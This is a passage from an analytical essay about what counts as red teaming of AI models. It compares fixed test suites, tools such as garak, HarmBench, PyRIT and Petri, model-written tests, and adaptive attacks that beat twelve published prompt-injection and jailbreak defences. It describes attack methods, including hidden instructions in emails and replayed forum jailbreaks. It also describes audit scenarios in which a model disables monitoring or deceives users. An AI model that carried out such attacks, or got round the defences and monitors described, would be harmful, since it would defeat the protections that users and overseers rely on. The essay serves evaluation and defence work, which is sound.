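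Without some minimum, the criterion includes very weak tests. A program that rewords each refused request once and then stops has adapted to its target, so it counts as red teaming just as much as one that searches for a month.

### Whether adapting the prompts is enough

Supporters of the human-adversary view can accept that programs adapt but object that they adapt only their inputs. A person chose the goal and the judge before the loop began, and the loop cannot change either. For example, when the supplier's chatbot gave away the engineers' schedule, a program that scored replies for account data would have given that reply a zero. It would then have dropped the questions that led to the reply at the select step, and a more efficient program would have dropped them sooner.

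AutoRedTeamer enforces this narrowness with a relevance checker, which has a rewritten test case replaced when it moves too far from the original risk. Zhou and colleagues have a sensible reason for the check, since without it the program could raise its success rate by finding failures unrelated to the risk under test. But a curious person might have followed the same digression and found something important. *TriPlay-RL* makes a related criticism, that the fixed, generic standards of success in earlier search methods often steered the attacker away from the target's actual weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* objects to the narrow focus on flaws in models, so a better search would not answer its criticism.

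However, human testers often don't choose their goals either. Schwartz and colleagues note that red-teaming challenges, organised events where people attack a model, require detailed instructions, rules of engagement and a policy defining which outputs are violations. Participants receive a goal and a judge, much as a program does. If red teaming required testers to choose their own goals, some of the best-known human exercises would not qualify, including the public competition at DEF CON, where the challenges were set in advance.

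The comparison is limited because a person with an assigned goal can still notice something else. Someone looking for account data might see the engineers' schedule and mention it to the organisers, even if it earned no points. Schwartz and colleagues value public participants partly because they may reveal failures that experts would not anticipate. A program can recognise and report results outside its goal only if its designers have given it a way to do so.

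Some newer systems do choose part of their goal. Given only the words "hate speech", AutoRedTeamer selects the specific harms to look for and the settings to test them in, and its judge uses that analysis when scoring replies. The software therefore sets part of its own standard for success. But a person still supplies the broad category, and the relevance checker keeps the tests within it.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a more recent system in which an AI agent does the technical work and the software grades the severity of each finding. The system is meant to let human operators "focus entirely on red teaming strategy". The division of labour resembles Microsoft's, with nearly everything automated except the choice of strategy, which proponents of the human-adversary view consider essential. The designers may have left strategy to people because programs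 choose goals badly, or because companies want to decide for themselves what to test. A company could also give a human tester fixed instructions for the second reason, so leaving strategy to people does not show that a program would do it worse.

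## The view that fixed test suites count too

When the electricity supplier sends its chatbot the same 500 messages after every update, nobody directs the test while it runs, and no message depends on an earlier reply. The broad view still counts this as red teaming because whoever wrote the messages did the adversary's thinking in advance. An ordinary quality check would test whether the right customer gets the right balance, but these messages were written to get another customer's balance, using excuses a dishonest caller might give.

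Many fixed suites also preserve attacks that people found, such as *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handmade jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than text strings that programs generate for the same purpose. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum may use it unchanged, and it may still work. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without any changes. If the expected attacker is a stranger with a copied prompt, replaying known jailbreaks imitates that attacker almost exactly.

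A fixed suite is also easy to repeat. Suppose the chatbot gives away data in reply to 20 of the 500 messages before an update and 12 afterwards. The supplier can see which 14 of the old failures have gone and which 6 are new. Randomness in the replies may explain some of the difference, but the messages were the same both times, whereas an adaptive attack would probably have sent different ones. The supplier can also send the 500 messages to several models before choosing one.

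Smaller companies may have no other realistic option. Palo Alto Networks' *An Automated Approach to Red Teaming Language Models and AI Applications* argues that specialists are expensive and that manual test results depend on who does the testing. The company has an interest in saying so, but specialists are scarce, and that is a real problem for a supplier with no security researchers of its own.

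The arguments for counting a fixed test suite as red teaming are that people wrote the prompts to cause failure and that some of the prompts reproduce real attacks. Repeatability, comparison and low cost are good reasons to run a fixed suite, but they don't affect whether it counts as red teaming.

Supporters of the broad view can also point to how people use the term. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) allow that red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea" covering many ways to reduce harm, though they warn that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theater. Srivastava and colleagues call one widely used test set a "standardized red-teaming benchmark". The security company Prompt Security says AI red teaming "is not a checkbox exercise" and applies the term to a process in which customers choose threat categories, the software runs "a structured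 set of adversarial tests", and customers repeat the scan after each change.

### What the available tools do

CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and related evaluation tools. Eighteen could test a target directly, while the other five assisted testers, for example by generating prompts. Most of the 18 ran predetermined prompts through a predetermined pipeline, which might include an attack that alters the prompts before the target receives them. Over half used AI models as judges. None offered explicit infrastructure for human scoring, although testers can read the logs that many tools produce. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the AI judges were.

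The survey only partly supports the broad view's claim about usage. CSET found the 23 tools through people in the red-teaming community, so the sample isn't representative, and some of the tools may be general evaluation software that red teams also use. CSET itself typically thinks of red teaming as interactive and iterative, and says that fixed pipelines don't imitate human testers well.

CSET places the tools on a spectrum between two designs. A *benchmark-style tool* comes with its own prompts and a fixed threat model, so it is quick to start using but hard to change. An *evaluation harness* provides the software for running tests and leaves most of the content to the user. CSET's example of a harness is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. With a benchmark-style tool, the electricity supplier could have a score the same day, but the prompts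 might not include any questions about a neighbour's bill. With Inspect, its programmers would have to supply the 500 messages and write code for any custom test. This test would fit the chatbot much better, but it would still be a fixed suite if they sent the messages unchanged.

CSET's example of a benchmark-style tool is garak, free software that NVIDIA maintains. CSET says garak's threat model centres on prompt injection, in which an attacker uses oddly formatted text to make a model ignore its earlier instructions.

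That description fits only part of the current software. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists 21 families of *probes*, each testing for a particular kind of failure. Many send stock prompts, including well-known jailbreaks. Besides prompt injection, the list covers false claims, malware and recommendations of nonexistent software packages. NVIDIA says that garak combines "static, dynamic, and adaptive probes". One probe uses a small language model to react to the target's replies, but it tests only for toxic language, and NVIDIA calls it a prototype.

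In one of garak's newer probes, described in its reference documentation, an attacking model converses with the target and develops its prompts as it goes. Another, Agent Breaker, examines the tools available to an AI agent, looks for weaknesses in each, and attacks through conversation. Both are automated attacks, and the first clearly adapts. A company that says it tested its model "with garak" may therefore have run a fixed suite, an adaptive attack or both.

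In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) call the tool they built a "framework, rather than a benchmark tool" and say that treating its results as a benchmark would be pointless, because users can customise every run. They want testers to explore a system and discover problems nobody had specified. But they acknowledge that many of the built-in probes follow a set plan, which can make an audit brittle and limits what it covers.

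Inie and Derczynski, who had earlier listed manual work among the defining characteristics of red teaming, also co-wrote the garak paper. The paper describes a grid of attack strategies against possible vulnerabilities, much like the spreadsheet one of their interviewees used, and presents garak as a way to automate the search. It says this automation "can be part of human-driven red teaming". This claims less than the broad view does, since a part of red teaming need not be red teaming when done alone. The project is named less carefully, as "garak" stands for "Generative AI Red-teaming & Assessment Kit", while NVIDIA also calls it a vulnerability scanner.

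NVIDIA has since added a feature that makes garak more like a benchmark. As garak's *Calibration* explains, the software compares a target's pass rate on each probe with the pass rates of a reference group of recent models. The result is a *Z-score*:

*Z* = (*p* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *p* is the target's pass rate, *μ* is the reference group's average and *σ* is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its results vary. Suppose the reference models pass 60 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A target that passes just over 70 per cent of the time then scores above +1, which garak's documentation describes as "much better than average", even though it fails on almost 30 per cent of its replies. The documentation warns that a model can do well by this measure and badly in absolute terms.

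garak's *FAQ* says that the results have no scientific validity and that scores from different probes cannot be meaningfully compared. Calibration doesn't break the second rule, because it compares different models on the same probe. But ranking models on a shared set of tests is a large part of what people use benchmarks for, whatever the original paper intended.

### HarmBench and the test of DeepSeek R1

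Srivastava and colleagues call the test set *HarmBench* a red-teaming benchmark. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built it because researchers were testing automated attacks in at least nine different ways, which made their results almost impossible to compare. One overlooked setting was the length of the target's reply. Changing it could alter the attack success rate by up to 30 per cent with the simple judges used in earlier work, which searched for particular phrases.

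HarmBench contains 510 "behaviours", of which 400 use only text and 110 include an image. Each behaviour describes something harmful that a model might do, such as helping with a cybercrime or writing misinformation. To choose them, the researchers used GPT-4 to summarise four AI companies' acceptable-use policies, then wrote the behaviours by hand. A behaviour is therefore an attack goal, and may not be the message the target model receives.

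An attack method first turns the behaviour into one or more test cases. The target replies to each, and a program judges whether the reply exhibits the behaviour. For a behaviour *y*, an attack method *g* and a target *f*, the attack success rate is

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*)

where *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*N*</sub> are the test cases that *g* produced, and *c* is 1 if the judge counts the reply as a success for the attack and 0 if it doesn't. The score depends on the attack method as well as the model. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences and found that no attack or defence was effective in every case.

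This makes "red-teaming benchmark" ambiguous. It can mean a benchmark for comparing red-teaming methods, which is what Mazeika and colleagues set out to build, or a benchmark that counts as red teaming when someone runs it on a model. A company could report a HarmBench score after sending the model the 400 text behaviours as written, or after letting an adaptive program rework each one.

Mazeika and colleagues' definition of red teaming gives some support to the broad view. They define it as designing test cases to elicit a given behaviour from one or more models, and do not require the designer to see any replies first. Someone who wrote a list of prompts in advance could meet that definition. But the definition is about designing the prompts, so a company that only ran somebody else's list might not have done any red teaming.

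In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used HarmBench to test R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cisco reports that the team drew 50 of the 400 text behaviours at random and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each. The algorithm succeeded on all 50. Software detected refusals, and people helped to verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

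Cisco's 100 per cent is the share of behaviours for which the algorithm found at least one jailbreak, whereas HarmBench's formula gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

Cisco wrote that the result contrasted "starkly" with those of other leading models. That is fair for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Capacity, a trade publication, reported rates of 26 and 36 per cent, but not for Meta's Llama 3.1, whose rate was 96 per cent according to Futurism. On a test of 50 behaviours, DeepSeek's model therefore did worse than Meta's by two. The models can be compared because they faced the same test set, but such a small difference is weak evidence of which one is safer. The ranking can also depend on the kind of test. In a later report on 15 closed models, Cisco found that the models ranked differently in tests using single messages than in tests using longer conversations.

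Cisco called the exercise a "security assessment" that used "algorithmic jailbreaking", and did not call it red teaming. ITPro introduced HarmBench as a framework for "automated red teaming", while Fortune (2025) wrote that the researchers had bombarded the model with 50 common jailbreak prompts. A reader of Fortune's description would probably imagine a fixed list, but the researchers had run an algorithm on every item. Cisco mentions its team's earlier work on TAP, an adaptive program, but doesn't explain whether the new algorithm used the target's replies. A supporter of the adaptive-search view would need to know that to decide whether the test was red teaming. On the broad view, the test counts either way, which makes the term easier to apply but less informative.

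### Microsoft's red team and its automated product

Microsoft's red team published the lesson that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. Three months later, Microsoft (2025) launched the AI Red Teaming Agent, a product built on the team's PyRIT toolkit.

The Agent starts from a prepared set of prompts or attack goals. Microsoft's documentation lists four kinds of harmful content that the Agent looks for: hateful or unfair, sexual, violent, and related to self-harm. The Agent can send the prompts directly or first apply an "attack strategy". Many of these strategies disguise the wording by a fixed rule, while others spread the attack over a conversation. A language model trained for the purpose can play the attacker. Other models then judge the replies. The Agent calculates an attack success rate and produces a scorecard to help the customer decide whether the system is ready for release.

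Such a run can adapt when its strategy uses the conversations, but the fixed disguises only produce a longer fixed suite. PyRIT's documentation, also from Microsoft, separates adaptive attacks from fixed-script ones. It also gives the name "Red Teaming" to one attack, in which a model probes the target turn by turn, so the toolkit still uses the term in its narrower sense.

The product's documentation says that the Agent helps evaluate "known risks at scale", and repeatedly calls its runs "automated scans". Measuring known risks is close to what the red team says benchmarks do. The two positions are compatible if the Agent is a tool for red teams and a scan is only part of their work. Microsoft nearly says this when it recommends combining automated tools with expert human analysis and reviewing the results before acting on them, since the judges can make mistakes.

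But the documentation also calls each scan a "red teaming run", and customers can easily adopt that wording. A developer's post on a Microsoft community site describes "red-teaming" a question-answering application with automated attacks. The developer ran the application with three different models, and the attacks succeeded 0, 2 and 12.5 per cent of the time. The model that scored 0 per cent also had a Microsoft content filter in front of it, which caught many of the attacks. The result is useful to someone choosing a setup, and the developer explains the filter clearly. But a reader who saw only "red teamed, 0 per cent" would not know about the filter or that the attacks were automated.

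### Whether running a prompt set is only a scan

The essay *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater* objects to this use of the name. Its author built automated testing tools at Giskard, an AI testing company, and admits he "happily marketed" such tools as red teaming. He says he has too often seen companies run adversarial prompts against a model, collect the outputs, produce an attractive report and call the work red teaming. He calls this "adversarial evaluation" and compares it to running a vulnerability scanner.

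His reason is that the difficult part of red teaming is thinking about a specific system, including who uses it and how it might fail in ways that aren't on any checklist. This takes time, creativity and knowledge from several disciplines. People can run a prepared set of prompts on a new system without anyone having thought about that system.

He thinks everybody should run the scan as a first step, since it costs little, scales well and may catch failures early. He also doesn't insist on the cybersecurity meaning of red teaming. He reads the 2023 executive order's definition as closer to a penetration test and accepts that AI developers have adapted the term. He objects to companies using the name to disguise shallow work, and says the field needs honesty about what people did rather than better terminology.

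A supporter of the broad view can accept most of this. Suppose the electricity supplier's staff spend three weeks studying their chatbot, its customers and past cases of fraud, then write 500 messages aimed at the weaknesses they expect. They have done the thinking that matters on the essay's account, even if they never change a message during the test. A company that downloads 500 prompts from the internet has done much less, although it also runs a fixed suite. The supporter can reply that the essay has distinguished careful from careless red teaming, and that careless red teaming still counts as red teaming, just as a careless penetration test is still a penetration test.

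The reply works for the suite that the staff wrote for their own chatbot. It is less convincing when they run the same suite for the tenth time after a minor update, or when another company borrows it. The messages still reflect the original writers' thinking, but nobody is thinking about how to test the current system. Supporters could reserve the term "red teaming" for suites that people designed for the system being tested. That would exclude the shared test sets used to compare models, and much of the usage that supports their view applies the term to those sets.

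They could instead accept the comparison with scanning and argue that it does no harm. An article in SecurityBrief defends automated red teaming in roughly this way. In its account, the tester starts from a threat model, runs known attack patterns at scale, and passes the results to people who fix the problems, as in ordinary vulnerability management. The article then calls this "automated penetration testing", which blurs the distinction that the security standards draw between a scan and a penetration test.

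Vulnerability scans are still useful under their own name, and fixed test suites could be too. The best reason to call these suites red teaming is that "benchmark" also covers tests of arithmetic and general knowledge, so readers need a way to know that a test was designed to make the system fail. The essay's term, "adversarial evaluation", already makes that clear without implying that anyone studied the particular system or tried a second approach after the first failed.

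## Tests written by a language model

A language model can write either a fixed list of test messages or one side of a live exchange with the target. Researchers have called both kinds of test red teaming from early on. Both count on the broad view, but only the live exchange counts on the adaptive-search view, and neither counts on the human-adversary view unless a person directs the work. A developer who writes only that "a language model red teamed our chatbot" leaves out which kind of test the model wrote and whether a person directed it, which most readers would need to know.

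### Four ways to generate a question

The usage goes back at least to February 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. In their method, one model, the *generator*, writes a test question for another, the *target*, and a *classifier* estimates the probability that the target's reply is offensive. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a large language model from the AI company DeepMind. The generator was also Gopher, and the classifier was a much smaller version of it.

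The researchers tried four ways of generating questions. In *zero-shot generation*, they gave the generator the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. It produced half a million different questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7 per cent) drew an offensive reply. In *few-shot generation*, they showed the generator five of those questions as examples before it wrote each new one, favouring examples that had drawn offensive replies. In *supervised learning*, they trained the generator further on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, so that it would write more questions like them.

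In *reinforcement learning*, the generator earns a higher reward the more offensive the classifier rates the target's reply. Such training can settle on a single successful question, so Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the generator's starting habits. Training minimises

*L* = (1 − *α*) *L*<sub>attack</sub> + *α* *D*

where *L*<sub>attack</sub> rewards offensive replies and *D* measures how far the generator's choice of words has moved from where it began. A smaller *α* lets the generator drift further.

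The table compares the results with those for questions that paid human adversaries wrote. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions in a set overlap in wording, so a higher figure means more repetition.

| Source of the questions | Does it use the target's replies? | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | Yes, to choose examples | 7.7% | 44.3 |
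| Supervised learning | Yes, as training data | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.4 | Yes, throughout training | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.3 | Yes, throughout training | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Human adversaries | No | 11.7% | 48.5 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the people because they wrote their questions for other chatbots, while three of the four methods used replies from the chatbot being tested.

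Of the four methods, all but zero-shot generation adapt between questions, though each question still starts a new conversation. In a separate experiment, the generator also adapted within a conversation, using the chatbot's replies to write its next message, for up to eight messages on each side. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as these conversations went on, so single questions would have missed some failures.

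Perez and colleagues call all of this red teaming. They wanted to find failures without paying people to write every question, and for that purpose it matters little whether a question came from a fixed list or a search. On the adaptive-search view, however, the half-million zero-shot questions were a very large fixed suite, and red teaming began when the replies started to influence the questions.

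Later in 2022, Perez and a group at Anthropic used a similar method but called it evaluation, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had language models write and filter questions about how a model tends to behave, such as whether it repeats a user's opinions back to them. They made 154 datasets this way, with labels recording which answer would show the behaviour. Crowdworkers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the labels.

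The difference in purpose helps explain why those datasets needed quality checks. A bad question wastes very little when the aim is to find failures, and Perez and colleagues wrote in the earlier paper that a few successes among thousands or millions of questions would be enough. But irrelevant questions and wrong labels distort the result when the aim is to measure how often a model behaves in some way. This distinction between finding and measuring is not the same as the distinction between adaptive and fixed tests.

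### Auditors, targets and judges

Newer tools can build a whole situation around the target. Anthropic's open-source *Petri* (2025) uses one model as an *auditor* and another as a judge. A person first writes a *seed instruction*, which describes a scenario and often a strategy. In one seed, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator who wants a patient's case reviewed. The files include a memo revealing that managers shut down AI systems that recommend expensive treatments. The seed tests whether the target disables monitoring before recommending an expensive treatment.

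The auditor writes the target's instructions, plays the user, and invents the results when the target tries to open a file or run a command. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as whether the target deceived the user. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models.

Petri's auditor pursues promising leads and drops unproductive ones, so it easily meets the adaptive-search criterion. Anthropic nevertheless calls the exercise "automated auditing", and has since described Petri as a "toolbox of alignment tests". Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as an "auditing agent", although Meridian Labs develops it with the UK AI Security Institute's Red Team.

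There may be a good reason to call this auditing rather than red teaming. Anthropic found that early auditors sometimes pressured the target into behaviour that is of interest only when it arises unprompted. An attacker may apply as much pressure as the threat model allows, but pressure can spoil a test of whether a model will deceive people on its own. Petri also does work closer to ordinary red teaming, since some of its seed instructions have the auditor play someone seeking help with a crime.

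*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring one behaviour at a time. A person describes the behaviour and may supply example transcripts. One model works out what the description covers and writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. A model then acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and simulating any tools, and a judge scores the result. The first benchmarks cover 16 models and four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour. The paper reports the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10.

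Bloom normally adapts, because the model playing the user responds to what the target does. A researcher can also set it to send every target the same single message, which makes it a fixed suite. Gupta and colleagues describe both as "behavioral evaluations", and Anthropic calls Bloom an "evaluation tool". Because the same tool can produce very different tests, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to publish the settings file with any result. That file would show whether the test had adapted.

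Anthropic also runs such audits before releasing its own models and reports them in *system cards*, the documents in which a developer describes a model and its testing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic conducted 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and that a judge scored the target on roughly 30 dimensions. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its "most aligned model to date" on this audit.

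Another Anthropic system card lists the automated behavioural audit under "Alignment assessment". The words "Red Teaming" appear in a different chapter, in the title of a benchmark for models that use tools, and attacks by "adaptive attackers" come after it under a separate heading. A supporter of the adaptive-search view would have to disregard these headings, because the one containing "Red Teaming" introduces a benchmark. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the whole programme as "pre-deployment evaluations", which avoids the problem.

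### Whether the generator repeats itself

A language model can produce any number of tests, but they may be variations on a few ideas. In a reinforcement-learning experiment by Perez and colleagues, the generator with the weakest penalty drew offensive replies 42.3 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had mostly found one weakness: the chatbot responded badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. Anyone who read only the success rate might have thought that the generator had found thousands of weaknesses.

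Model-written questions need not be repetitive. In the same experiment, the zero-shot questions overlapped less in wording than the human ones. With the stronger penalty, the model's questions succeeded slightly more often than the human adversaries' and were only a little more repetitive. A much smaller generator did better still when the researchers used few-shot generation and strongly favoured successful examples. It drew offensive replies 13.4 per cent of the time, with a Self-BLEU of only 33.7.

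These figures measure variety in wording, not in the harms that a test can uncover. Perez and colleagues provide some evidence on harms. They listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most likely to signal offensiveness, found that 37 of them did not occur anywhere in the human dataset, and concluded that the generator had found failures that people had missed. The two methods probably do cover different kinds of question, since over a third of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 per cent of the zero-shot ones. But a new phrase may still reflect a kind of failure that people had already found.

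*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) tried to encourage variety more directly by adding a term to the generator's training that favours prompts whose numerical representations in the target model lie further apart within each batch. Prompts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so this should discourage the generator from merely rewording one idea.

Bloom instead lets the researcher choose how varied the scenarios should be. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten distinct scenarios with four variations on each. Gupta and colleagues had another model rate the variety of whole sets, and its ratings closely followed the setting. The setting therefore seems to work, but it cannot extend the range of scenarios that the model writing them is able to produce. In a test on political bias, the questions differed considerably depending on which model wrote them. GPT-5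 wrote largely neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model did.

For now, most of the variety in Petri comes from people. Anthropic says that the models available in 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations once a person had framed the task. This partly supports the human-adversary view, though it describes only one year's models. Earlier experiments with Gopher are a partial exception. When Perez and colleagues asked the generator for groups of people whom the chatbot might insult, it produced many that nobody had listed in advance. Because it also produced odd entries, such as gnomes and people who like brunch, the researchers recommended that a person review the results.

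Repetitive style can be a problem even when the scenarios differ. Anthropic compared the messages that Petri's auditors wrote while playing users with a large set of real chats. The auditors used "curious" 233 times as often as real users and "genuine" 183 times as often, and their messages contained nearly six times as many questions. A target might recognize a test from these habits and behave differently. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the output of Anthropic's two newest models included suspicions of being tested more often than that of any other recent Claude model. The article does not connect this with the auditors' wording, and unrealistic scenarios could equally be responsible. Anthropic has experimented with a filter that rejects needlessly unrealistic moves by the auditor, and expected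 it to bring a moderate improvement.

### Whether the generator and judge miss the same things

The generator and the judge are often the same model or close relatives. If training has left both poor at recognizing some kind of harm, the generator will seldom produce tests for it and the judge will seldom flag it. The results would look clean, and the transcripts would not reveal the gap. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that biases in training data limit both the generator and the classifier.

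Their own classifier had a fault of this sort. It flagged 3.5 times as many of the generator's questions as of the chatbot's replies. The researchers found the fault only because they compared these two figures and looked for a cause in the classifier's training data. A human adversary had always spoken first in that data, so the classifier had learned to treat opening messages as more suspect. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

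A generator that learns from a faulty judge could learn to trigger the judge's mistakes. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists prompts that a trained generator wrote for Meta's Llama 2 chatbot. In reply to one rambling, barely grammatical prompt, the chatbot said, among other things, that children cannot give consent. The judge gave this reply a 0.97 probability of being toxic, although it reads more like a refusal. The paper also reports that no human participant drew a reply scoring above 0.5, and presents this as evidence of the strength of automated methods. If the judge often makes mistakes like this one, part of the generator's advantage may come from exploiting errors that the human participants hadn't found.

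There is also some evidence that judges rate models from their own developer more favourably. When Anthropic had five models judge the same transcripts, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of other developers' models were closer to theirs. The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did. They may both have been right, but agreement between two closely related models is weak evidence of that.

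Anthropic addressed this by using each of the five models as both auditor and judge. The 25 combinations gave every target 2,775 scores from 555 transcripts, and averaging them dilutes the preferences of any one family. Mixing models can also expose a weak auditor. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show particular quirks. GPT-5 barely brought out one of these, a tendency to become steadily more peppy. The altered and normal models' scores differed by about 1 point out of 10 when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about 6 points for the other auditors. A developer that had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was hardly there.

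Another remedy is to compare judges' scores with people's. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and found that Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their own, where 1 would mean that both put the transcripts in the same order. That is good agreement, but the sample is small, and they had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying this model's mistakes. This check can show that a judge misread a conversation, but it cannot reveal a harm that none of the generator's scenarios raised.

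Anthropic has tested favouritism separately by telling Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether their scores rose. *Section 4b*, a summary of another part of the Mythos Preview card, reports a difference of less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and more noticeable favouritism in Haiku 4.5. This suggests that the label has little effect on newer judges' scores. The test does not measure whether judges miss the same faults as the model they are judging.

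It may even help if the model generating the tests is closely related to the target. Perez and colleagues expected a generator to be good at finding problems that it shares with the target. In one case, Gopher generated a question asking for the email address of a specific organisation, which Gopher as the target had memorised. An unrelated model might never have generated that question. This suggests using a related model to write the tests and an unrelated model, or a person, to judge them. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* goes some way towards independent judging by having the red team first study the target's outputs, choose its own labels for them, and build a measure of failure from those labels instead of using a ready-made classifier.

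### How the three views classify generated tests

Suppose the electricity supplier downloads 10,000 messages that a language model wrote last year and sends them to its chatbot unchanged. Under the adaptive-search and human-adversary views, this isn't red teaming, as with any replayed list. Under the broad view, it is red teaming if the messages are adversarial, but that condition can be hard to apply. The zero-shot questions for Gopher were mostly ordinary, and only the search for bad replies afterwards was adversarial. If that search is enough, then rereading last month's customer conversations to look for the chatbot's mistakes would also count as red teaming.

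Under both the adaptive-search view and the broad view, a live auditor such as Petri's counts as red teaming, at least when it plays someone trying to make the target fail. Under the human-adversary view, it depends on how people use the auditor. A researcher who writes a seed, reads the transcripts, notices something odd and writes a new seed to pursue it is directing the search and using the auditor as a tool. A team that runs the same 1,150 scenarios on each new model and compares the scores has done most of its thinking in advance, even if the auditor improvises freely within each scenario.

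The supplier could also have a model write messages specifically for its own chatbot. If the model works from a description of the chatbot and never sees a reply, the list is tailored but not adaptive. Even supporters of the broad view who reserve the name "red teaming" for suites designed for the system under test would accept this list, although they might hesitate over a design that no person had thought about. If the model revises the messages after seeing the chatbot's replies, supporters of the adaptive-search view would count the writing as red teaming, but not a later replay of the list. A supporter of the human-adversary view would ask whether anyone at the supplier had studied the chatbot, chosen which messages to send and read the replies.

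## What fixed tests miss, and what a clean result shows

If fixed suites and adaptive attacks always gave the same result on the same system, the electricity supplier could run whichever was cheaper, and the adaptive-search view would only be about what the term "red teaming" means. Researchers have compared the two, mostly by taking a defence that had done well on a fixed test and attacking it with a program that learns from its failed attempts.

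### Twelve defences tested again

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on 12 published defences. The developers of most of these defences had claimed attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. For example, if the supplier's chatbot could open customers' emails, an email might contain a hidden instruction to forward another customer's bill.

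Three of the defences add wording to the model's instructions, three train the model on examples of attacks, and four use a separate filter on the model's input or output. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check that the developers hope attackers won't know about.

The clearest comparison uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while exposed to hidden instructions meant to divert it. Nasr and colleagues used 80 of its test cases. The fixed attack was AgentDojo's standard template. The adaptive attack was a search program that received the target's responses and could make up to 800 queries per case. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the defences on two underlying models.

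| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

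The template never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so a developer who tested a defence on that model with the template alone would have got a clean result that had nothing to do with the defence. The template was more useful on Gemini, where it got past five of the seven defences at least some of the time. The other two, PIGuard and MELON, stopped it completely, but the search program still beat them in 71 and 89 per cent of cases respectively. PIGuard was relatively successful, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

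The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search program reached 96 per cent. Automated attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got the model to do a different task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Data Sentinel's developers had reported almost no missed attacks in tests that included some adaptive ones. A weak adaptive attack can therefore mislead a developer much as a fixed suite can.

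Part of these gaps may come from persistence rather than adaptation, because the template had one wording and the search program had up to 800 tries. A fixed list of 800 varied wordings would have been a fairer comparison, but Nasr and colleagues did not test one. But two of their observations suggest that adaptation mattered. The program attacking Data Sentinel did badly at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that succeeded. On one Llama model, the search program beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95 per cent of the time with it.

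Nasr and colleagues also left out some promising designs. In CaMeL, for example, the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written, so the attack would have failed automatically in most of the chosen cases. They note that such designs suit only some tasks. Their results show that 12 defences were much weaker than they had looked, but don't show how a different kind of defence would perform.

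### The human competition

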